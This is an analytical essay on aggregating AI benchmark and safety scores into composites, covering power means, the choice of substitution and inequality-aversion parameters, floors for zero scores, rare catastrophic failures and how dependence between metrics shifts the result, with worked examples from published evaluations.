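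*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates models in ten cognitive domains to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching a well-educated adult. On a scale of 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.9 for general knowledge, 1.0 for reading and writing, 1.0 for mathematics, 0.7 for reasoning, 0.5 for working memory, 0 for storing long-term memories, 0.4 for retrieving them, 0.4 for vision, 0.6 for hearing and 0.3 for speed. The plain average is 0.58.

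Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strong domains hide a complete lack of memory, and recalculates the score with several stricter means, including the geometric mean. With a floor of one millionth in place of the zero, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent. The nine other scores multiply to 0.009072, so the calculation is

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.157

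Raising the floor from 0.000001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000. The tenth root reduces this to a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the score rises to 39 per cent. GPT-4, which scored 27 per cent on the plain average, had four zeros, so the floor affects it even more.

| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 15.7% | 68 times |
| 0.01 | 9.3% | 39.4% | 4 times |

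The result also depends on the scale on which the floor is applied. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, where a floor of one millionth would give a result of 9.9 per cent for GPT-5. Reproducing the published 16 per cent requires the 0-to-1 scale used in the appendix.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 0.3 for storing memories and is otherwise the same, and concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains. This model has no zeros, so its geometric mean is 55 per cent with either floor. The gain over GPT-5 is 40 percentage points with the lower floor and 16 with the higher one, so 24 of the 40 points come from choosing the lower floor.

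The paper suggests that the floor can represent the smallest ability a test could detect. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't justify a floor of one millionth. A model that passes none of 100 items could still have a true pass rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and no ordinary benchmark has the millions of items needed to detect a pass rate of one in a million. A floor based on the number of items would usually lie between 0.001 and 0.05. Evaluators who use such a floor should publish the score for at least two floor values.

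Whether a zero appears also depends on whether the evaluator treats each skill as a separate metric or first averages the skills within each domain. GPT-5's 0.7 for reasoning is a weighted average of five skills, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the same five skills would be 0.19.

### Pass/fail data

For a single pass/fail metric, the EDE over items depends only on the pass rate when ε is below 1. When ε = 1 and a floor replaces the zeros, the EDE is the floor raised to the power of the failure rate, so the result also depends on the arbitrary choice of floor. A model that fails 10 per cent of items would score 0.63 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.25 with a floor of one millionth.

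When two or more metrics are measured on the same items and ε = 0, no floor is needed. If β is 1 or more, the composite score is the joint pass rate, which is the share of items that the model passes on every metric. For example, if a model passes 90 per cent of items on one metric and 80 per cent on another, its joint pass rate is between 70 and 80 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap.

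| Dependence | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comonotonic | 85% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Independent | 85% | 78.5% | 72% |
| Countermonotonic | 85% | 77.5% | 70% |

In the comonotonic case, every item that passes on the second metric also passes on the first, so the joint pass rate is the lower of the two rates, 0.8. Under independence, it is their product, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the countermonotonic case, no item fails on both metrics, so 10 per cent of items fail on the first, another 20 per cent fail on the second, and the remaining 70 per cent pass on both. The score rises with dependence here because β is larger than ε. At β = 0, an item that passes on only one metric gets half of its possible score, and the pairing has no effect.

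The joint pass rate has a practical advantage over most composites because a buyer can understand it without knowing about the Atkinson index. It is strict, however, because an item that fails one metric counts the same as an item that fails both.

### Rare failures

Success rates of 0.99 and 0.999 have nearly the same effect on the combined score, although a model with the first rate fails ten times as often. If two models with these rates both score 0.900 on a second metric, with equal weights and β = 1, their combined scores are 0.944 and 0.948. The less safe model can match the other by raising its second score from 0.900 to 0.908. If the first metric is resistance to requests for help with a biological weapon and the second is willingness to answer harmless questions, few evaluators would think that improvement makes up for the extra failures. A higher β doesn't help, because it moves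 weight towards low scores and both success rates are high.

Pass rates also leave out how bad each failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 per cent) used the proportion of a binary outcome as their main or only metric, without regard to severity. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. The counts come from manual coding, and the paper advises readers to treat them as indicative.

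An evaluator can account for severity by weighting failures. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They took four levels of urgency, numbered 0 to 3, from a clinical assessment tool and used expert judgement to convert them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. These weights make a failure at level 3 ten times as serious as one at level 1, where the original numbers would have made it three times as serious. The composite needs this kind of judgement because a scale such as 1 to 5 only ranks severity, but the formula treats the numbers as amounts.

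Severity weights still allow compensation, since ten failures at level 1 count as much as one at level 3. They also don't remove the compression near the top of the scale. If all the failures on a metric are equally severe, 0.99 and 0.999 stay as close together as before.

Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate by how often users make the request and by the severity of the result. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo refused 65 per cent of requests for sexual content and 68 per cent of requests about violence and extremism. But requests for sexual content were about 7.5 times as common in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so an estimated 2.1 per cent of all queries produced sexual content, against 0.25 per cent for violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat is not a representative sample and that harm may not grow in proportion to frequency.

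A composite score for buyers comparing models should exclude frequency of use. In the teenage mental-health benchmark, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell short of a good response 12.5 per cent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because its platform had an estimated 59 per cent of use, compared with 3 per cent for claude-sonnet-5's. The burden estimate may help a regulator set priorities, but including it in a composite would penalise a model for being popular.

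Fixing the compression itself requires a different scale, such as the negative logarithm of each metric's failure rate, −log₁₀(f). This counts the nines in the success rate, so 0.9 scores 1, 0.99 scores 2 and 0.999 scores 3. Zero still has a clear meaning, because a model that always fails scores 0. In the example with the second metric at 0.900, the less safe model would have to raise it to 0.968 instead of 0.908 to catch up. Risk analysts already work in powers of ten. Yu and colleagues cite a framework for AI risk with likelihood levels from one in ten to one in a trillion.

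The logarithm also has drawbacks. An improvement from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.99, although the second improvement prevents 100 times as many failures. The evaluator can only apply the logarithm to failure rates for groups or topics, since a single item that passes has a failure rate of zero and an infinite score. A model that refuses all 200 of *XSTest*'s unsafe prompts also gets an infinite score, though the result is only enough to conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. The evaluator would have to cap the score at the highest value the test supports, about 1.8 here. Differences between very safe models would then depend on the number of prompts in each benchmark.

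For catastrophic failures, a separate limit is usually better. The evaluator sets a maximum failure rate, excludes any model that exceeds it, and calculates the composite only for the rest, so no score on another metric can make up for exceeding the limit. Safety engineers have long worked this way, setting target probabilities of dangerous failure for industrial systems. The drawbacks are that excluded models get no composite score, and that two models with almost equal failure rates are treated very differently if only one exceeds the limit.

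Testing against such a limit also takes many prompts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. A model whose true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, would pass that test only 22 per cent of the time.

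## Setting the two parameters

Once the metrics are on a common scale, the evaluator has to choose β and ε, each of which sets the exponent of a power mean. The substitution parameter β controls how much strength on one metric can offset weakness on another within the same unit, while the inequality aversion ε controls how much well-served units can offset badly served ones. Test results cannot determine either parameter, but the evaluator can derive both from judgements about simple cases, which are easier to debate than exponents.

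### One question for each parameter

Suppose that, with one user, a model scores 0.9 for giving safe advice and 0.5 for answering harmless requests. What score on both metrics would be equally good for that user? With equal weights, an answer of 0.70 implies β = 0, 0.67 implies β = 1, and 0.64 implies β = 2.

To set ε, the evaluator considers two users with combined scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and names the score that would be just as good if both users had it. The arithmetic is the same as for the other parameter, so an answer of 0.67 implies ε = 1, but an evaluator can reasonably answer the two questions differently. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* suggests another way to ask about ε. The evaluator imagines being one of the two users, without knowing which, and names the certain score they would accept instead of this gamble. Aversion to risk then takes the place of ε. The two versions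 can produce different answers, because a person may be cautious about their own prospects and still not mind inequality among other people.

The answers 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64 are so close that an error of 0.03 changes the parameter by 1. A more uneven pair of scores spreads the answers further apart.

| β or ε | Even score as good as 0.9 and 0.5 | Even score as good as 0.9 and 0.1 | Value of a small gain at 0.4, relative to the same gain at 0.8 |
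|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 32 |

The last column gives evaluators a third way to choose a parameter. With equal weights, a small gain on the lower score counts (higher score ÷ lower score)^β times as much as the same gain on the higher one, and the same formula holds for ε. An evaluator who would give up at most two points on a score of 0.8 to gain one point on a score of 0.4 has a parameter of 1, and one who would give up at most four has a parameter of 2. Ruffle and colleagues used ε = 0.5 for brain-tumour patients, which is mild by this measure because a small gain for a patient with half another's score counts about 1.4 times as much as the same gain for the other patient.

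A person's answers may not fit any single parameter value. Someone who answers 0.67 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second has implied a parameter of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The power mean assumes that only the ratio between scores matters, which isn't true of some people's judgements. A person whose answers conflict can revise one of them or accept the formula as an approximation.

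If the weights are unequal, a low answer to the question about β may only mean that the second metric is more important. The evaluator can separate the effect of the weights from that of β by also asking about the reversed profile, 0.5 and 0.9. Whatever the weights are, the two answers add up to 1.40 if β = 0 and multiply to 0.45 if β = 1. For example, answers of 0.78 and 0.62 imply β = 0 and a weight of 0.7 on the first metric.

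It helps to check the chosen ε against more realistic proportions of users. If 99 users have a score of 0.9 and one has 0.1, the EDE is 0.88 at ε = 1, 0.83 at ε = 2 and 0.32 at ε = 5. Someone who chose 0.58 in the two-user case, which implies ε = 5, may see the 0.32 and think that ε = 5 gives the low-scoring user too much influence.

*Fairness through Experimentation* tunes ε to the decision-maker and allows different values for different uses and metrics. This is risky if the decision-maker has already seen the scores. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) requires anyone who combines its dimensions to declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. The same rule would suit β and ε.

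### Whether the parameters should be equal

Setting ε equal to β has practical advantages. As with the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, the evaluator then needs only each metric's marginal distribution, and the order of aggregation doesn't change the score. Having one parameter instead of two also leaves the evaluator less room to choose values that favour a particular model.

Setting the two parameters equal can be right in principle when the units are topics or test items. Every number in the table is then a result for the same model, and no person has a claim to any row. An evaluator who dislikes a low score on privacy questions may have no reason to care whether other scores in the same row or in the same column make up for it.

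The case for equal parameters is weaker when the units are people. Decancq and Jordá see no a priori reason for the parameters to be equal, because they represent distinct aspects of the evaluation. They mention an observer who looks only at the worst-off person (an infinite ε) without treating the dimensions of well-being as perfect complements (an infinite β). In a safety evaluation, such an observer could accept that very safe advice makes up for some needless refusals to the same user, but not that one user's good experience makes up for another's bad one. These views call for a low β and a high ε.

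The reverse combination, a high β and a low ε, suits harms to third parties. If a model helps someone build a weapon, it matters little which user received the help, but no amount of helpfulness elsewhere should excuse it. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their Systemic Risk Index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reword each item in several ways and also place it in a simulated deployment. In the dashboard's worst-case view, each item gets its lowest score across these conditions, and the index is the plain mean over items. If the conditions are the metrics and the items are the units, β is infinite and ε is 0.

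Scores fall by 14 to 37 points when a reader switches from the average to the worst case. Part of that fall would occur even if a model were equally reliable under all conditions. For example, a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each item under each of five conditions would average 0.90, but its lowest score on each item would average 0.59. A very high β therefore makes a composite sensitive to chance and to the number of metrics, which are both reasons against choosing one.

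Separate parameters are the better default when the units are people and the evaluator has joint data. Without joint data, setting the parameters equal is convenient but doesn't reflect a considered view about fairness.

### The β of existing composites

Most safety composites have β = 0, usually without mentioning that this is a choice. HELM Safety averages its five benchmarks, and HELM AIR-Bench, a sister leaderboard, averages four categories of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models, but works in a similar way. Seven experts grade nine companies in six domains, choosing their own weights, and the institute averages their assessments. Anthropic's grades range from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety. In grade points, its six domain grades average 2.55, close to its published overall score of 2.66.

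In that index, six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety, which is worth zero points. Raising β to 1 or more would give all six an overall score of zero. Their published scores range from 0.33 for Mistral to 1.32 for Meta.

Geometric means, with β = 1, are less common in AI safety. The Human Development Index switched from β = 0 to β = 1 in 2010. Emmerson and colleagues use a weighted geometric mean to adjust their safety score s for a model's capability c, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

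adjusted score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Readers set the weight w with a slider. At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets an adjusted score of 57. If two models have the same safety score, the adjustment gives the more capable one a lower score, on the reasoning that its failures could do more damage.

The harmonic mean corresponds to β = 2. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses it to combine a safety score with a compliance rate, which is 100 minus the over-refusal rate. The stated reasons are that the harmonic mean is often preferred for rates and that it penalises very low scores. The first reason is weak here. The harmonic mean is correct for some rates, such as speeds over equal distances, but the pooled pass rate on two equally large sets of prompts is the arithmetic mean of the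 two pass rates. The second is a real reason, but it is a value judgement and does not explain why β should be 2 rather than 1 or 3.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, also chose the harmonic mean, for a benchmark of how well models handle long inputs. They wanted to stop a model from earning a high score by excelling in only one category. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. (The paper gives 50.6, apparently a slip.)

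When β is infinite, the combined score is the minimum of the individual scores. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, recommend the minimum as the default for safety-critical evaluation. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean of 0.79 suggests a competent system, but the minimum is 0.41. Their default applies to serial dimensions, where failure on one undermines the meaning of the other, as when a helpful answer to a criminal request is still unsafe. It doesn't extend to parallel dimensions, whose failures are independent, as with performance in English and in Spanish. Above all, they want evaluators to declare whatever rule they use.

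This distinction is a useful guide to β because it depends on whether the higher score still has any value when the lower one fails. But the minimum is less cautious than it looks. If the four scores in the example were pass rates on the same responses, between 16 and 41 per cent of responses would pass on all four metrics, and 32 per cent would if the failures were independent. The minimum score is 41 per cent, the top of that range.

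Some evaluators don't let safety trade off against anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) averages the other aspects of an agent's reliability but treats safety as a hard constraint, because an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1 per cent of the time could still have an excellent average. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* reports a profile of eight dimensions instead of one score, and places an agent in the lowest of five bands for safety if it takes unsafe actions at least 20 per cent of the time. No value of β reproduces such a rule, because a power mean changes gradually with each score.

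### Averaging over β instead of choosing it

Instead of picking one value of β, Fourati proposes averaging the power mean over every exponent from −1 to 1, which corresponds to β from 2 down to 0. The last column shows the scores this method gives GPT-4 and GPT-5, based on Hendrycks and colleagues' ratings of the two models in ten cognitive domains.

| Model | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | Average over the range |
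|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati rejects both the arithmetic mean and the minimum, which changes only when the weakest domain improves. Even the harmonic mean can fall towards zero when a model's scores are uneven across domains. Averaging over the range is meant to keep some of the strictness without letting one weak domain determine the result.

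But choosing the end points of the range is now the value judgement. GPT-5 would score about 46 per cent if the average covered only β from 0 to 1, and about 1 per cent if it covered only 1 to 2, largely because a tiny floor value replaces its one zero. The published 24 per cent is the midpoint of these two figures, and extending the range to β = 3 would lower it to about 16 per cent. Giving every exponent in the range equal weight is also a choice.

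An evaluator who is uncertain about β could defend the average by treating the weights as probabilities, but would then need a reason to think that β is as likely to be above 1 as below it. Fourati instead supports the averages on the grounds that they are close to the models' results on hard external tests. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests have no common unit. If ARC-AGI-2 had been harder, GPT-5's score would no longer have been close to its average, even though the model was the same.

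The average therefore mostly hides the judgement rather than avoiding it. The full curve of scores against β, which Fourati also recommends, is more informative. In a second analysis, with 17 benchmarks, the curve for Gemini 3 Pro was above those for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the range. People who disagree about β within that range can still agree that Gemini 3 Pro comes first.

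### How much β matters

Such agreement is common. Huang and colleagues recalculated their ranking of 26 models with other types of mean and compared the results with the harmonic-mean ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. One ranking covers inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and the other covers up to a million.

| Rule | Up to 128,000 tokens | Largest move | Up to 1 million tokens | Largest move |
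|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 places | 0.997 | 1 place |
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 places | 0.999 | 1 place |
| Minimum | 0.945 | 7 places | 0.988 | 2 places |

Two features of the benchmark contribute to this stability. First, the models differ widely in overall ability, with scores from 33 to 78 in the shorter setting, so moderate changes in the formula rarely close the gap between them. Second, the comparison only varies β across three broad categories. Within two of them, Huang and colleagues always take plain averages. In the longer setting, GPT-5.2 scored 98 for learning from examples in the prompt and 31 for answering questions, but both scores are averaged into one category score before the harmonic mean is taken, so the difference between them doesn't lower the final score.

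HELM AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, gives a similar result. It tests whether models refuse requests in risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute collected the category scores of eight models in November 2025, and the table below combines these scores with equal weights.

| Model | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
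| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rank the models in the same order, with Grok-4 below DeepSeek R1. The minimum reverses these two, because R1's lowest category score is 0.28 and Grok-4's is 0.30. It also puts Grok-4 above GLM-4.5-Air, and Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3. Grok-4 passes R1 at a β of about 8. At that value, a gain at one score counts 256 times as much as the same gain at twice that score. The other two swaps happen at β values of about 9 and 13. Few evaluators who answered the earlier questions would end up with a β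 this high.

β changes so little here because the four categories rank the models in much the same order. If one model scores higher than another on every metric, it has the higher combined score at any β and with any weights. That is true of 23 of the 28 possible pairs in the table. β can only reverse the remaining five, and three of them do reverse when it is high enough. The ATLAS results fit this explanation. The rank correlation between its two main categories was 0.74 in the shorter setting and 0.88 in the longer one, and the minimum changed the ranking less in the longer one.

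Ranks are less stable when models have similar averages but different weaknesses. In the Systemic Risk Index, xAI leads Z.ai 59.6 to 59.3 on the plain average of four risk categories, but trails 58.4 to 58.9 on the geometric mean.

Gilda and Gilda found much larger changes on HELM Lite, a general capability leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests. The top five models by average and the top five by weakest result did not overlap, and one model moved 21 places. But this probably has more to do with scale than with β. A model's weakest result there tends to be on an unusually hard test, such as a translation test where they cite a score of 0.26. That test uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and even good translations score far below 1. Ranking models by their lowest raw score therefore mostly compares them on the test with the lowest scores.

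β can affect decisions even when it doesn't change the ranking. If a buyer required a combined score of at least 0.50 on HELM AIR-Bench, GLM-4.5-Air would pass at β = 0 and β = 1 but fail at β = 2. β can also change the apparent rate of improvement. In Decancq and Jordá's data, global inequality in well-being fell by about 50 per cent between 1980 and 2015 at β = 0, but by about 40 per cent at β = 1.

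A published composite also gives developers a reason to work on some weaknesses before others. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.29 for system and operational risks and 0.68 for legal and rights-related risks. At β = 0, a one-point improvement in either category would raise its composite score by the same amount, but at β = 2, a one-point improvement in the weaker category would raise it about 5.5 times as much as one in the stronger category.

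## Which way dependence moves the score

Together, β and ε also determine whether a model's composite score rises or falls when its weaknesses on different metrics fall on the same units. Suppose the marginal distributions stay fixed, but units with high scores on one metric more often have high scores on the others. This increase in dependence raises the Atkinson index and lowers the composite score if ε is greater than β, does the opposite if ε is less than β, and has no effect if the two are equal. Decancq and Jordá credit this rule to François Bourguignon, who published it in 1999 in a comment on a handbook chapter about multidimensional welfare.

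The following example has two metrics with equal weights. On each metric, half the units score 0.9 and the other half score 0.4.

| Parameters | Score if comonotonic | Score if independent | Score if countermonotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, ε = 1 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.650 |
| β = 1, ε = 0 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| β = 1, ε = 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

In the comonotonic case, half the units score 0.9 on both metrics and half score 0.4 on both. Each unit's two scores are equal, so they combine to 0.9 or 0.4 at any β, and only ε affects the result. In the countermonotonic case, every unit scores 0.9 on one metric and 0.4 on the other. All units then have the same combined score, so only β affects the result. Both results are therefore power means of 0.9 and 0.4, with parameter ε in the first case and β in the second. The mean falls as its parameter rises, so the comonotonic score is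 lower exactly when ε is greater than β.

The same two power means also determine the size of the effect. With β = 0, moving from the countermonotonic to the comonotonic case lowers the score by 0.025 at ε = 0.5, 0.050 at ε = 1 and 0.096 at ε = 2. Decancq and Jordá likewise found that the choice of copula mattered more for world inequality in well-being as ε and β moved apart. The effect also depends on how large the parameters are. At β = 4 and ε = 5, which are as far apart as β = 0 and ε = 1, the score falls by only 0.019, because power means change little once they are near the lowest score.

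### Why the rule holds

The example compares only very regular patterns, so the general rule needs a proof. It starts by separating the part of each unit's combined score that is a simple sum:

Sᵢ = w₁·xᵢ₁^(1−β) + w₂·xᵢ₂^(1−β) + … + wₘ·xᵢₘ^(1−β)

The combined score Uᵢ is Sᵢ raised to the power 1/(1−β). The second step of the composite raises Uᵢ to the power 1−ε, which is the same as raising Sᵢ to a single power θ:

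Uᵢ^(1−ε) = Sᵢ^θ, where θ = (1−ε)/(1−β)

EDE = [ (S₁^θ + S₂^θ + … + Sₙ^θ) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

When β and ε are both below 1, the average of S over all units doesn't depend on the pairing. It adds up one term for every cell in the table of units and metrics, and a new pairing only moves terms between rows.

The pairing does affect how spread out S is. Suppose one unit is ahead on the first metric and another is ahead on the second. If they swap scores on the second metric, one unit now has the higher score on both. Its S is larger than either unit's was before, the other's is smaller than either was, and their total is unchanged. Seth (2009), in *A Class of Association Sensitive Multidimensional Welfare Indices*, calls such a swap an association increasing transfer. Repeating these swaps until no unit is ahead of another on one metric and behind it on the other produces the comonotonic arrangement,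 where S is as spread out as it can be.

The effect of this spread on the average of S^θ depends on the shape of the power function. If ε is greater than β, then 1−ε is smaller than 1−β, so θ lies between 0 and 1 and the function is concave, meaning it rises ever more slowly. The unit whose S fell therefore loses more S^θ than the other unit gains, and the average of S^θ falls. If β is greater than ε, θ is above 1, the function is convex (it rises ever faster), and the average rises. If ε and β are equal, θ is 1, and the average of S^θ is the average of S, which hasn't changed.

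The last step raises this average to the power 1/(1−ε). This exponent is positive when ε is below 1, so the score moves in the same direction as the average, which completes the proof for this case. The index moves in the opposite direction because the pairing does not affect the average unit in its denominator.

With β = 0 and ε = 0.5, for example, S is the plain average of a unit's two scores and θ is 0.5. In the countermonotonic arrangement, every unit has an S of 0.65, with a square root of 0.806. After the swaps, half the units have an S of 0.9 and half have an S of 0.4. Their square roots are 0.949 and 0.632, which average 0.791. Squaring the average square root gives a score of 0.650 before the swaps and 0.625 after.

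When one or both parameters are above 1, some signs change, but they change in pairs. 1−β is negative if β is above 1, so the unit with the best scores has the smallest S instead of the largest, but the swaps still spread S out.

| Parameters | θ | Shape of S^θ | Average of S^θ after swaps | Outer exponent 1/(1−ε) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β < 1 < ε | below 0 | convex | rises | negative | falls |
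| 1 < β < ε | above 1 | convex | rises | negative | falls |
| ε < 1 < β | below 0 | convex | rises | positive | rises |
| 1 < ε < β | between 0 and 1 | concave | falls | negative | rises |

This leaves the cases where a parameter is exactly 1. If ε = 1, the composite averages the logarithm of U, which is log S divided by 1−β. Because the logarithm is concave, spreading S out lowers the average of log S. After the division by 1−β, this lowers the composite if β is below 1 and raises it if β is above 1. If β = 1, the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores replaces S, and the composite averages an exponential function of this sum. The exponential is convex, so spreading the sum out raises that average. This raises the composite if ε is below 1, where the outer exponent is positive, and lowers it if ε is above 1, where the exponent is negative. If both parameters are 1, the composite averages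 the sum of logarithms, and the pairing cannot affect it.

### What counts as more dependence

The proof covers only changes that a series of such swaps can produce. With three or more metrics, one of the two units must end up with the higher score on every metric. *Multidimensional Inequality and Human Development* (Seth and Santos, 2020) gives an example in which one person scores 8, 9 and 9 on three dimensions and another scores 9, 8 and 6. After the swap, one has 9, 9 and 9 and the other has 8, 8 and 6. Bourguignon and a co-author earlier used a looser definition that required a closer link between only two of the dimensions. In *Inequality, Interactions, and Human Development*, Seth (2009) objects that such a change can weaken the links with the remaining dimensions, so it is unclear whether dependence has increased overall.

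Even with two metrics, a correlation coefficient is also not enough to predict the score. In the earlier example, three groups of users score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on each metric, with β = 0 and ε = 2. If the same group is best on both metrics and the other two swap ranks, the score is 0.540. If the same group is worst on both and the other two swap ranks, the score is 0.500, almost as low as the comonotonic score of 0.491. The correlation is 0.5 in both cases. When ε is well above β, the score depends most on whether the lowest scores fall in the same group.

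This problem can be much more extreme in risk analysis. De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation Under Dependence Uncertainty*, prove that losses with an arbitrarily small positive correlation can look independent up to some threshold and coincide perfectly beyond it. In their example, a bank has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1 per cent chance of default, and the correlation between defaults is below 0.1. The bank's worst possible once-in-a-thousand-years loss is about 50 times what it would estimate if it had never observed such an event. An evaluator with joint data should therefore count the units that score low on all metrics, as well as calculate a correlation.

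### When overlapping failures are better, and when they are worse

Suppose the units in the first example are test prompts, and a model answers each prompt many times. One metric is the share of answers that are safe, and the other is the share that are correct. An answer is useful only if it is both. If the two kinds of failure are independent within a prompt, the useful share for each prompt is the product of its two scores. In the comonotonic case, this is 0.81 for half the prompts and 0.16 for the other half, so 48.5 per cent of all answers are useful. In the countermonotonic case, it is 36 per cent for every prompt. More answers are useful when failures overlap, because an unsafe answer is already useless whether or not it is also wrong. An evaluator who cares about the total number of useful answers should choose a β greater than ε, as in the joint pass rate for pass/fail items.

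Now suppose the units are users and the metrics are the quality of medical advice and the avoidance of stereotyped answers. In the countermonotonic case, every user gets good results on one metric and poor results on the other. In the comonotonic case, half the users get good results on both and half get poor results on both. The averages are the same, but many people would think the model in the second case treats its users less fairly. Decancq's *Copula-based Measurement of Dependence Between Dimensions of Well-being* (2009) quotes a similar case from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, in which half of a population is poor and half has no access to higher education. Pogge judges the society more unjust if these are the same people. An evaluator who agrees should choose an ε greater than β.

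Both views are valid, because users, unlike prompts, have a claim to fair treatment. The same test results could be used for both calculations if each answer is linked to a prompt and a user.

In the lecture slides *Inequality and the multi-dimensional measurement of development*, Bourguignon (2010) sides with the users, though the slides are about income and health. If society adds up individual welfare (ε = 0) and β is positive, the best arrangement is for the richest people to also be the healthiest. Bourguignon calls this result undesirable and points out that a high enough ε reverses it. Like Decancq and Jordá, Bourguignon sees no reason for the two parameters to be equal.

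A third view doesn't fit the formula. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Decancq discusses, held that a person's standing in one sphere of life should not affect their standing in another. On this view independence is ideal, and negative dependence is no better. But when ε is greater than β, the score keeps rising as dependence goes from zero to negative, from 0.624 to 0.650 in the first row of the table. An evaluator who only wants to prevent weaknesses from accumulating on the same users will therefore also reward a model for doing well on different metrics for different users.

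With β = 1 and ε = 0, the countermonotonic case has an index of 0.077, another positive index when all units are equally well served. *What do normative indices of multidimensional inequality really measure?* (Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe, 2015) explains such results by dividing the index into inequity, the gaps between people who are better and worse off, and inefficiency, the gains people could make by exchanging goods. If one person holds 0.9 of one good and 0.4 of the other, and a second person holds the reverse, they could trade until each held 0.65 of both. Inefficiency accounts for the whole index in this example. Users cannot trade safe answers for helpful ones, so in a safety evaluation inefficiency is better understood as a loss from unbalanced performance.

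### The case for a score that responds to dependence

The idea that inequality depends on how outcomes are paired goes back to Atkinson and Bourguignon (1982), in *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status*. They concentrated on two dimensions and looked for conditions under which everybody with a certain kind of value judgement would prefer one joint distribution to another, rather than reducing the dimensions to a single index. For example, somebody might judge that a gain in health matters less for a person who already has a high income. Anybody who accepts this and adds up welfare over people will regard a society as worse off if income and health become more closely linked while their marginal distributions stay the same. This approach needs no values for β or ε, but it leaves many pairs of distributions unranked.

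Bourguignon's 1999 index ranks all of them, but it requires choosing the two parameters. It averages U^(1−ε) over people but omits the final root, so the result is not an equally distributed equivalent. Seth shows the effect of this omission with data from the Mexican state of Tabasco. At β = 0.05, Bourguignon's measure of inequality rises from 0.0025 to 0.0043 as ε goes from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls to 0.0015 at ε = 0.9. As ε approaches 1, the power 1−ε approaches zero, so every person's term approaches 1 and measured inequality approaches zero. With the root restored, the three values are 0.0028, 0.0086 and 0.0148, so greater aversion to inequality always produces a higher measure of inequality.

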